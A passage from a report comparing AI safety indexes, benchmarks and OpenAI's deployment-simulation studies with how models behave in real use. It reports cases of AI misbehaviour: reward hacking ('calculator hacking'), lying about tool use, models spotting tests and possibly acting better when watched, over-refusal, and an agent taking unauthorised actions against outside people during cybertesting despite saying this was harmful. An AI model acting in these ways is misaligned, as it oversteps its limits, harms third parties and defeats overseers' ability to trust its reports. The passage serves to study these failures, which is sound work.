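| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

In both editions, the companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Meta rose in the ranking when it started answering, and xAI fell when it stopped. Answering is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, and the answers can also provide evidence for other indicators. For example, companies can use the survey to share unpublished whistleblowing policies.

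Companies that take safety seriously are probably more willing to fill in the survey, so the survey itself may not have affected the grades. In summer 2025, only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) answered it, and Anthropic received the highest grade without answering (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

Meta rose two places overall, and its domain grades improved in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Some of this reflects real work, including a detailed safety report on its Muse Spark model with tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks. But its grade for current harms, the domain closest to real-world harm, fell from D+ to D-. A New Mexico jury had found Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, with penalties of $375 million.

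xAI's grade for current harms was an F in both editions. In between, its Grok chatbot produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children, according to researchers whose estimate the institute cites. The letter couldn't go any lower. xAI's largest drops were in governance, from D to F, and information sharing, from C to D.

Some of the movement probably comes from instability in the grading. In winter, only 0.19 points separated the companies in fourth to eighth place, and Meta would have placed fourth with 0.08 more points. Two of the eight winter reviewers then left and one joined, leaving seven. If one of the seven grades a company a full letter lower in every domain, its score drops by 0.14. A single reviewer's effect may be larger, since not every reviewer grades every domain.

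Governance grades fell from D to F at xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek at the same time, although reviewers noted no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers at Z.ai or DeepSeek. A stricter panel seems a likelier explanation than three companies getting worse together. Within a year, DeepSeek's overall score rose from 0.37 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) to 1.02, then fell to 0.47. Its practices may have changed a little, but probably not enough to explain both changes in score.

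The institute could measure this instability by having the current panel regrade some of the previous edition's grading sheets without seeing the old grades, then comparing the results. Until it does, the order of the lower-ranked companies deserves little trust. The gap between the top three and the rest is more reliable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have held the same places in each of the last three editions, and none of their scores changed by more than 0.07 points between the last two.

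### Whether other company ratings agree

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies on how they manage risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, using 65 criteria with fixed weights. Fixed weights make the result easier to reproduce than a reviewer's overall impression. But the study measures what each company commits to do in its framework, and a company may not follow even an excellent framework.

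SaferAI's company ratings from 2025 can be set beside the index from that summer:

| Company | SaferAI rating, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 2.64 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.10 |
| Meta | 22% | 1.06 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 1.76 |
| xAI | 18% | 1.23 |

SaferAI and the index agree on first and second place, but SaferAI ranks Meta third of the five companies and the index ranks it last. SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down for making few firm commitments, despite its safety research, whereas the index gives credit for research. Neither ranking is necessarily wrong, but a buyer choosing between Meta and Google DeepMind would favor a different company depending on which ranking they used.

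Agreement between the Future of Life Institute's ratings and SaferAI's is also weaker evidence than it looks. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers give the grades. Raters who rely on the same documents can agree with each other and still misjudge the risk.

### How AILuminate grades a model

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, grades individual AI systems. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the preview version of the benchmark that became AILuminate. The researchers used templates to produce 43,090 prompts, which tested for seven of the 13 kinds of hazard they had defined. The prompts imitated typical, malicious and vulnerable users, all of them adults chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant.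 The researchers warned against using this version to judge real systems and did not name the models they tested.

The first full version, AILuminate 1.0, came out in December 2024 and covered 12 hazards. The system under test answers a large set of prompts that MLCommons keeps hidden, and a group of other AI models judges whether each answer breaks MLCommons' written rules. MLCommons then compares the share of violations with that of a reference system based on openly available models:

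| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | More than 1.5 and up to 3 times the reference system's share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's share |

Only the top MLCommons grade has a fixed meaning, because the lower grades depend on how a system compares with a reference system. A chatbot that breaks the rules in 0.9% of its answers gets "very good" if the reference system breaks them in 2%. If MLCommons later adopts a reference system that breaks them in only 1%, the same chatbot drops to "good" although its behaviour hasn't changed. The lower grades are useful for comparing systems tested against the same reference, but they don't show how often a system breaks the rules, even on the benchmark itself.

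### A leaderboard from 2026

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ranks models on its AI Dashboard using six tests, and the Future of Life Institute includes the results in its evidence. The tests measure:

- how often attackers can make an AI agent leak secrets or disobey its instructions
- how often a model helps with hazardous questions about viruses
- how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy on 2,500 expert-written questions
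- how often a model lies under pressure
- how much it deceives others in text-based games
- how much needless harm it does in text-based adventure games

The dashboard averages the six results, and a lower average is better. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average of the eight models in the institute's table, at 34.8, and Mistral's model had the worst, at 69.3. Few people would accept this average as a measure of risk, because it gives a point of overconfidence about exam questions the same weight as a point of help with dangerous virology.

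xAI's Grok 4.3 came third, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though xAI had an F for current harms. None of the six tests asks a model to make or edit pictures, so the dashboard could not have detected the problem behind xAI's worst incident. This doesn't show that the dashboard fails to predict other harms. It also isn't a fair test of forecasting, because the scores came months after the incident.

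Leaderboards also rank some models differently. The institute reports four sets of benchmark results. Z.ai's model came first on AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse requests that break laws or company policies, but sixth of eight on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University. Mistral's model came last in all four sets, and Meta's had no results in any of them.

Small decisions about how to treat missing or strange results can affect a model's score as much as its behaviour does. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero on HELM Safety's multiple-choice test of social bias. Random guessing would do better, so the marking software probably couldn't read the model's answers. The institute's table leaves out the zero and gives Gemini an average of 0.87. Including it would lower the average to 0.70 and move Gemini from joint fourth to seventh. Mistral's model also scored worse than guessing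 on this test, at 0.14, but the table includes that result in its average of 0.67. Without it, Mistral's average would be about 0.8, roughly level with DeepSeek and Z.ai.

The AIR-Bench table has a similar problem. It lists an overall score of 0.77 for Gemini, but Gemini's scores in the four categories range from 0.81 to 0.85, so the overall score cannot be an average of them. The reviewers had these tables when they graded the companies.

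Model scores go out of date quickly as well. The institute's evidence for xAI covers Grok 4.1 in one domain and both 4.2 and 4.3 in another, so the company's grade doesn't describe any one model. Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in the same month that the institute stopped collecting evidence on Opus 4.7. An AI model may be obsolete before anyone has counted its failures, whereas a hospital keeps much the same network for years, which gives researchers time to count its breaches.

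### When refusals stand in for harm

Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely on pass–fail proportions, which count a rude remark and instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the boundaries between levels.

Yu and colleagues also object that benchmarks measure something two steps removed from harm. Researchers first turn a harm into a set of test prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number such as the refusal rate. The prompts may not resemble what dangerous users ask, and a refusal may not prevent harm if the user can find the same information elsewhere. Halving a toxicity score also doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users.

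A high refusal rate can be a fault. AIR-Bench rewards refusals, so a useless model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Z.ai's model had the best score on AIR-Bench but scored only 0.46 on XSTest, which penalises models for refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. Its high AIR-Bench score may partly be the result of refusing too much.

Most benchmarks also cover a narrow range of situations. The review found that 81% test only for risks that researchers already know well, using prompts chosen in advance. Only two of the 210 look for unanticipated kinds of failure. And 68% rely on a single exchange, so a model could pass them all and still fail in a relationship that develops over many conversations, as the lawsuits over suicides allege has happened.

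To show what a better benchmark might look like, Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. They weighted the results by how severe each situation was and how many teenagers probably used each chatbot. In conversations about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, so an ordinary leaderboard would show them tied. But they estimated that the burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for OpenAI's model, mostly because they assumed it had 59% of the users and Anthropic's had 3%.

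The estimate is rough because it depends on assumed usage and on an AI judge that agreed with an expert on 77% of 30 answers. It predicts potential exposure to poor answers, not deaths or injuries. Checking whether such estimates match behaviour in real use requires data from real conversations.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score might rise only because models are getting better at everything. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, tested this by combining each model's results on general tests, such as mathematics and factual knowledge, into one capability score, then measuring how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could improve its result on such a benchmark by training a larger model, without doing any safety work,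 and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety.

An AI safety score that follows capability is like a security rating that mostly reflects company size. It adds little if a buyer already knows how capable the model is. It could even rate a more dangerous model as safer, because a more capable model can do more damage. Yu and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is better than GPT-2 at almost everything but could help design a weapon, while GPT-2 is too weak to do so.

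Some benchmark makers have responded by choosing tests whose scores correlate less with general capability. According to the Future of Life Institute, scores on the six tests on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard correlate only weakly with it. The results on needless harm in adventure games fit this, since Mistral's model did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.7.

The test that compares a model's confidence with its accuracy is less convincing. Suppose a model is 90% confident in all its answers and right 10% of the time, a gap of 80 points. If its successor is equally confident but right half the time, the gap shrinks to 40 points only because the successor is more accurate. A low average correlation between safety tests and capability therefore doesn't guarantee that each test measures safety separately from capability. Leaderboards would be more informative for buyers if they published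 each test's correlation with capability beside its score.

### Security ratings of AI vendors

Security-rating firms now assess AI companies too. Black Kite's *The 2026 DBIR Is a Verdict on Traditional Third-Party Risk Programs* (2026) includes an advertisement for the firm's security assessment of 18,160 AI vendors. If Black Kite assesses them as rating firms assess other suppliers, the result covers things like unpatched software, exposed servers and leaked passwords, but not the output of a vendor's model.

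The incidents in the AI Safety Index show where a security rating based on outside scans could help. Security researchers outside DeepSeek found its unprotected database, which held more than a million records, including users' conversations. A good outside scan might have found it too. But no scan of xAI's servers would have revealed that Grok would produce sexualised images of children. A security rating is therefore useful to a customer worried about leaked data, but one worried about harmful answers needs tests of the model.

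Security ratings of AI vendors have some evidence behind them, because the hospital study and the insurance studies tested similar ratings against later breaches and claims. The sample of 18,160 vendors is also large enough for a proper test, unlike the index's nine companies. But most of those vendors probably build products on other companies' models, and they may be more like ordinary software suppliers than like OpenAI.

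### What the raters are trying to achieve

The Future of Life Institute says that competition may reward profit over safety. Its index is meant to counter this by making companies' practices visible and comparable, so that companies that fall short suffer damage to their reputations. The institute does not present the index as a forecast. MLCommons has similar aims, which Vidgen and colleagues list as helping to assess the safety of AI systems, tracking changes over time and creating incentives for improvement.

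A score can serve these purposes without predicting anything. A regulator who learns that a company has no whistleblowing policy can ask for one, just as a supplier manager can ask for a faulty server to be fixed. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an interest in saying so, but the number of companies that answered it rose from three in summer 2025 to five in the next two editions.

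Grades must be accurate to hold companies accountable, and critics can reasonably question who assigns them. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That doesn't make the grades wrong, but a panel with different views might give existential safety much less weight. Without that domain, every company in the summer edition would score higher.

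No one can test the existential safety grades by counting failures, because no existential catastrophe has happened. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, has asked companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of their systems is below one in a hundred million. Neither a record of ordinary incidents nor an average of reviewers' letter grades could establish a probability that small.

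Customers may use the index to forecast anyway. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* sensibly recommends using it to judge how vendors govern themselves rather than to rank their products. A company that rejects a vendor because of its D grade is still assuming that poor governance leads to harm. That assumption may be right, but the evidence for it has to come from outside the index.

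## AI safety tests compared with behaviour in real use

Checking whether a safety test predicts how often an AI model misbehaves requires counting the misbehaviour after release. Usually only the developer, not the benchmark maker, has the conversations needed to do this. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five benchmark makers and found no clear view among them of how to deal with doubts about whether results hold outside the test.

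OpenAI can compare safety tests with real use because it has both the test results and users' conversations with its models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the models' actual behaviour. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

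### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Their method, deployment simulation, re-runs real past conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave in use. It has five steps:

1. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
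3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another AI model judges every reply against fixed instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge applies the same instructions to the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model to check a train time. The researchers delete the old answer, the new model writes its own, and the judge decides whether the new model falsely claimed to have looked something up. If the judge flags 20 replies in 100,000 for this, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.

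Because the messages are a random sample, each kind of request appears about as often as it does in real use, so the results already include the correction that Yu and colleagues recommend for benchmark percentages. The correction can be large. On prompts OpenAI chose because earlier models handled them badly, GPT-5.4 gave harassing replies 21% of the time. In real use, the rate was 63 in 100,000, about 330 times lower. OpenAI warns that error rates on these hard prompts do not represent average use.

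The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user and a new model would affect each other over many messages. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement. The forecasts cover ordinary ChatGPT use, excluding business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data.

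### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of forbidden or harmful content, such as hate and help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. They tested forecasts for the GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases.

They first checked whether the simulation could predict which problems would become more common. Among forbidden-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so each comparison was a tie, which the researchers counted as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts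 in 7 of 10. When smaller changes were included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16 of 27.

Hard prompts can also give false alarms. GPT-5.5's failure rate on the hate prompts was 13.2%, up from 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate text containing hateful language, and its rules allow such translations.

Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a model misbehaves in 10 replies per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation overstates forecasting skill, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare, so reusing the previous model's rates would probably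 give a high correlation too.

Williams and colleagues tested that alternative by comparing the simulation, for each kind of misbehaviour, with a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but on average it was no better. The study therefore did not show that the simulation had incremental validity, in the sense used for security ratings, over the GPT-5.2 figures that OpenAI already had.

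The researchers point out that the simulation beat the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and that these categories matter most to a release decision. This is a fair point about what a developer needs to know, but the comparison favours the simulation because the simple forecast was, by definition, wrong by at least that factor in all 11. Nobody knows before release which categories will change this much, either.

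Some of the GPT-5.4 results show what the method can and can't do:

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

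The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost perfectly. It also predicted that the rates of harassment and fabricated facts would fall, but they rose. It underestimated the rates of eight of the 11 kinds of harmful content, and underestimates are worse than overestimates for anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release.

The timing of the forecasts also weakens the result. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions publicly on 6 March 2026, before they had any data on GPT-5.4 in use. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts, both of which had favoured the simulation, and corrected them. The table gives the p-value for each version, where anything below 0.05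 meets the usual standard for ruling out luck:

| Version | Against the previous model's rates | Against the hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts OpenAI actually made before release did not clearly beat either rival. The researchers say the last result should not count as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes. Few of the security-rating studies were this open about their revisions.

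A forecast can also go out of date while the model stays the same. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week during a single model's release than it did between successive models. OpenAI adjusts a model's instructions after release, and users' questions change too. The GPT-5.4 forecasts covered only two weeks, starting a week after release.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, the worst miss in the table, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what the training was meant to teach.

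The researchers found the behaviour when they ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release. Had they done this at the time, they would have known about it before any user did. Unlike a fixed benchmark, the audit didn't need anyone to have thought of a test for the behaviour. But this is a single success, after the fact, with a fairly common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence that the audit would catch other new problems.

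For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 17 cases per million replies, but the observed rate was 352, about 21 times higher. Assuming that the rate had not changed since GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast of 110 per million, about a third of the observed rate.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again in the simulation. The model and the users' messages were the same in both, so any difference had to come from the simulated surroundings, which accounted for most of the largest errors. With perfect surroundings, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI had generated the simulated replies through different software from the live service. The researchers say they have since fixed this, and the next few releases should show whether they are right.

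### How often models recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which would make the test underestimate how often it misbehaves. Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise by giving complete transcripts to fresh copies of GPT-5.2 and asking them to classify each as coming from a test or from real use.

The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with only 5.38% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the real conversations labelled as tests came from people informally trying out the chatbot or asking for help with school assignments. The ordinary tests included mathematics, programming and checks for deception, and were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution".

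These figures show that a model can recognise a test when asked, which is different from noticing one unprompted. In the tests for deception and cheating, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. The model reasoned about oversight more generally in 62% to 76% of samples in those tests and 0.12% in real use.

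Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. A second AI model read the reasoning and judged that suspicion of a test affected decisions more in the deception tests than in simulated use, but nobody measured how much this lowered the failure rates. The near-100% figure also doesn't apply to every safety test. OpenAI says that many of its own tests use real users' messages and don't have this problem.

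Models sometimes suspect they are being tested even in real use. One reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says this happens when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which occurs in both real and simulated conversations.

### Whether outsiders can use public conversations

Deployment simulation needs private conversations, so an outside grader can't simply copy it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests WildChat as a substitute for those conversations. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish what they wrote.

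Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. An AI judge checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in at least roughly 200,000 real conversations for each model.

They had reasons to expect failure. The conversations were two to three years old, and people who agree to publish their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

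The forecasts were still informative. Their correlation with the observed rates was 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the observed rate. For a model that misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, that means a forecast between about 1 and 110 per 100,000. This range is far too wide for an insurer setting a price, but it is narrow enough to separate common problems from very rare ones, because the rates in the study differed by a factor of up to 10,000.

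A buyer may care more about which model is safer. For each kind of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models by their WildChat results and again by their behaviour in real use. The mean rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Swapping first and third place in a ranking of five models would give a correlation of 0.6 with the original ranking. Williams and colleagues report a similar test with three of the models, in which the better of two models could be identified from WildChat results 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

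Outside graders also usually can't see the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because developers hide it. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the analysis without showing this reasoning to the judge. For the eight kinds of misbehaviour that involve dishonesty or similar faults, this increased the average error only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, that is the difference between forecasting about 6 or 72 and forecasting 5 or 80. The exception was concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, presumably because a judge can't easily tell that a model is hiding doubts without seeing its reasoning.

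These averages depend on which models are included. When Williams and colleagues used only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the errors were a factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it.

WildChat did much worse on misbehaviour connected with agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools instead of only chatting. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, and found errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6 times, since the same six categories make up most of that average. The researchers probably calculated the two figures differently, but they don't explain how. Larger errors in these categories make sense either way, because people in 2023 mostly weren't asking chatbots to run long tasks.

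WildChat could help an outside organisation look for common faults in a chatbot, but it can't yet support a claim that one model is twice as safe as another. Only a developer has the private data needed to check forecasts of real-world failures. So far, the evidence covers only OpenAI's models.

### Agreement between two tests

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare fifteen models from four companies. The models answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, this time without a list of categories to follow.

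The resulting ranking shared eleven models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI model plays out invented scenarios to see whether another will deceive people, resist oversight or help with misuse. For those eleven models, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

This is the most impressive number in the study, but neither ranking in the comparison measures behaviour in real use. As with the company scorecards, their agreement doesn't show that either one predicts harm. Sheahan and Carroll found a correlation of 0.57 when they compared WildChat rankings with real use. That figure is more relevant to a buyer who wants to know about prediction, although the two aren't strictly comparable. The first covers overall scores for models from several companies, while the 0.57 covers single categories for five models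 from one company.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and don't know which is right. Everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency that also shows up in dangerous situations, which would make cheap tests more useful. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as making things up or agreeing too readily, and only slightly on the serious ones it was built to find. Both sets of scores also followed a similar trend over time, so the agreement may partly reflect differences between newer and older models.

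The comparison also has some limitations. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models in the published Petri chart from their release dates. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the models' ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

### Flagged replies and actual harm

Both OpenAI studies counted a reply as a failure if an AI judge flagged it. The same judge graded the simulated and the real replies, so comparing the two can hide its mistakes. If it misses half of all harassing replies in both sets, the forecast can look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high. The researchers had checked their judges beforehand, but judging some categories depends on the model's written reasoning being honest, and future models' written reasoning may reveal less.

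The data also covers flagged replies rather than injuries or losses, and none of it records what happened to users afterwards. The insurance studies, by contrast, counted claims.

OpenAI also supplied everything in the test: the models, the conversations, the judge and the researchers. Marsh McLennan, by contrast, did not share its clients' claims with Bitsight. Registering predictions in advance partly makes up for OpenAI's lack of independence, and Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to run the same checks.

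The worst failures may be too rare to forecast with simulated conversations. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one, while a service with a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures. Tests with deliberately dangerous prompts are still necessary for these failures, although they don't show how often the failures will happen.

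Other comparisons of tests with real use are less detailed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. These failures don't show that the scores are useless. Showing that would require evidence that models with lower scores failed just as often. The report also describes research that comes closer to this, in which error-prone models had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable ones.

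Differences in test procedure may be one reason that predictions based on safety scores fail. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which compares five benchmarks, concludes that a model's score depends on how the tester runs the test.

### Agents that act on their own

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their behaviour depends on what their tools return. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with the company's coding agent. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

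To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a third model one real and one simulated ending and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra information, the figure had been 11.6%. This is encouraging, but it only measures realism. The researchers used the method to forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour inside OpenAI and did not report whether the forecasts were accurate.

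Nubank, a digital bank, uses simulation as a filter, much as a company might use a security rating to decide which suppliers to examine. It bases its final decisions on live results. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank's staff run batches of 100 simulated conversations with a customer-service agent in under ten minutes to catch faults before they reach customers. Tools that would change something, such as a customer's account, return invented responses, so the simulation can't reveal the side effects of a mistake.

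An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows another way a test can mislead. In July 2026, the institute was testing the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and some safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected people and organisations outside the test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

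Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the most serious case in a simulation. They stopped the model just before the harmful step and added up to 16 facts to its notes indicating that its target was a real person who was not part of the exercise. Then they either let it continue or asked it about the situation.

When given about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue, it went ahead in every run, even with all 16 facts in its notes. Six of the seven models tested often acted against their own answers in this way. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models.

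A question-based safety benchmark would have given Mythos 5 credit for those answers, but they did not match its behaviour as an agent in these experiments. The researchers suspect that its safety training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they lack the information about its training to confirm this. The experiments cover only cybersecurity exercises, so the gap may be smaller in other work. Anyone using a question-and-answer score to predict an agent's behaviour still needs evidence that the two are related.

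Test recognition also complicates tests of actions. In a separate set of 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 attempted the final harmful step in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and another newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never did. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the drop in harmful attempts is due to better behaviour and how much to better test recognition.

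Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) allows a rough check of the company's earlier safety tests. It describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic says the reports it publishes with its models had described milder forms of the same behaviour, including recklessness in pursuit of a task. The earlier tests had therefore identified the right kind of problem but underestimated how serious it could become.

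The safety tests could not have given a useful rate either. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, a rate of less than one in 100 million. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, and a model without internet access can't break into outside systems. In the UK tests, where models were deliberately given access, they took unauthorised action in about one run in five.

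## What happens to scores when the rated parties try to improve them

A safety score may predict failures well until contracts, premiums or reputations depend on it. The rated companies then have a reason to raise the score, and the easiest way to do so may do little to lower the risk. Gaming a score means raising it without a matching fall in the risk it is meant to measure, which a company can do without being dishonest.

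### How a good predictor stops predicting

Suppose a rating firm grades 1,000 suppliers. Of these, 200 are careless and let staff log in with only a password, which an outside scan can't detect. Each year, 10% of the careless suppliers have a breach, and 1% of the 800 careful ones do. The firm can see only whether a supplier has an expired certificate, and it deducts 100 points for one. Expired certificates cause no breaches in this example, but 160 of the 200 careless suppliers have one, compared with 80 of the 800 careful ones.

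A manager told to raise the rating will renew a certificate, which takes an afternoon and earns 100 points. Requiring a second proof of identity at every login would cut a careless supplier's risk from 10% to 1%, but it might cost $50,000 and earn no points.

| | Before anyone acts | 90% of both groups renew | 95% of careless and 50% of careful suppliers renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers with an expired certificate | 240 | 24 | 48 |
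| Their yearly breach rate | 7.0% | 7.0% | 2.5% |
| Breach rate of all other suppliers | 1.5% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Share of breaches at low-rated suppliers | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| Total breaches | 28 | 28 | 28 |

If both groups renew equally, a low rating is as bad a sign as before, but 94% of breaches now happen at suppliers with good ratings. If the careless suppliers try harder to renew, perhaps because they are losing more contracts, the low-rated suppliers become slightly safer than the rest. Every renewed certificate is genuine, and the number of breaches hasn't changed.

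A fix made to raise a score can still prevent breaches if attackers could have used the fault it removes. For example, a supplier that closes an exposed remote-access service to gain points also removes a common route for ransomware. If many suppliers did this, breaches would fall, but the score would become worse at telling suppliers apart because fewer of them would have the fault. A researcher who tested the score after these fixes might conclude that it was useless when it had prevented breaches.

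### Disputed addresses and visible faults

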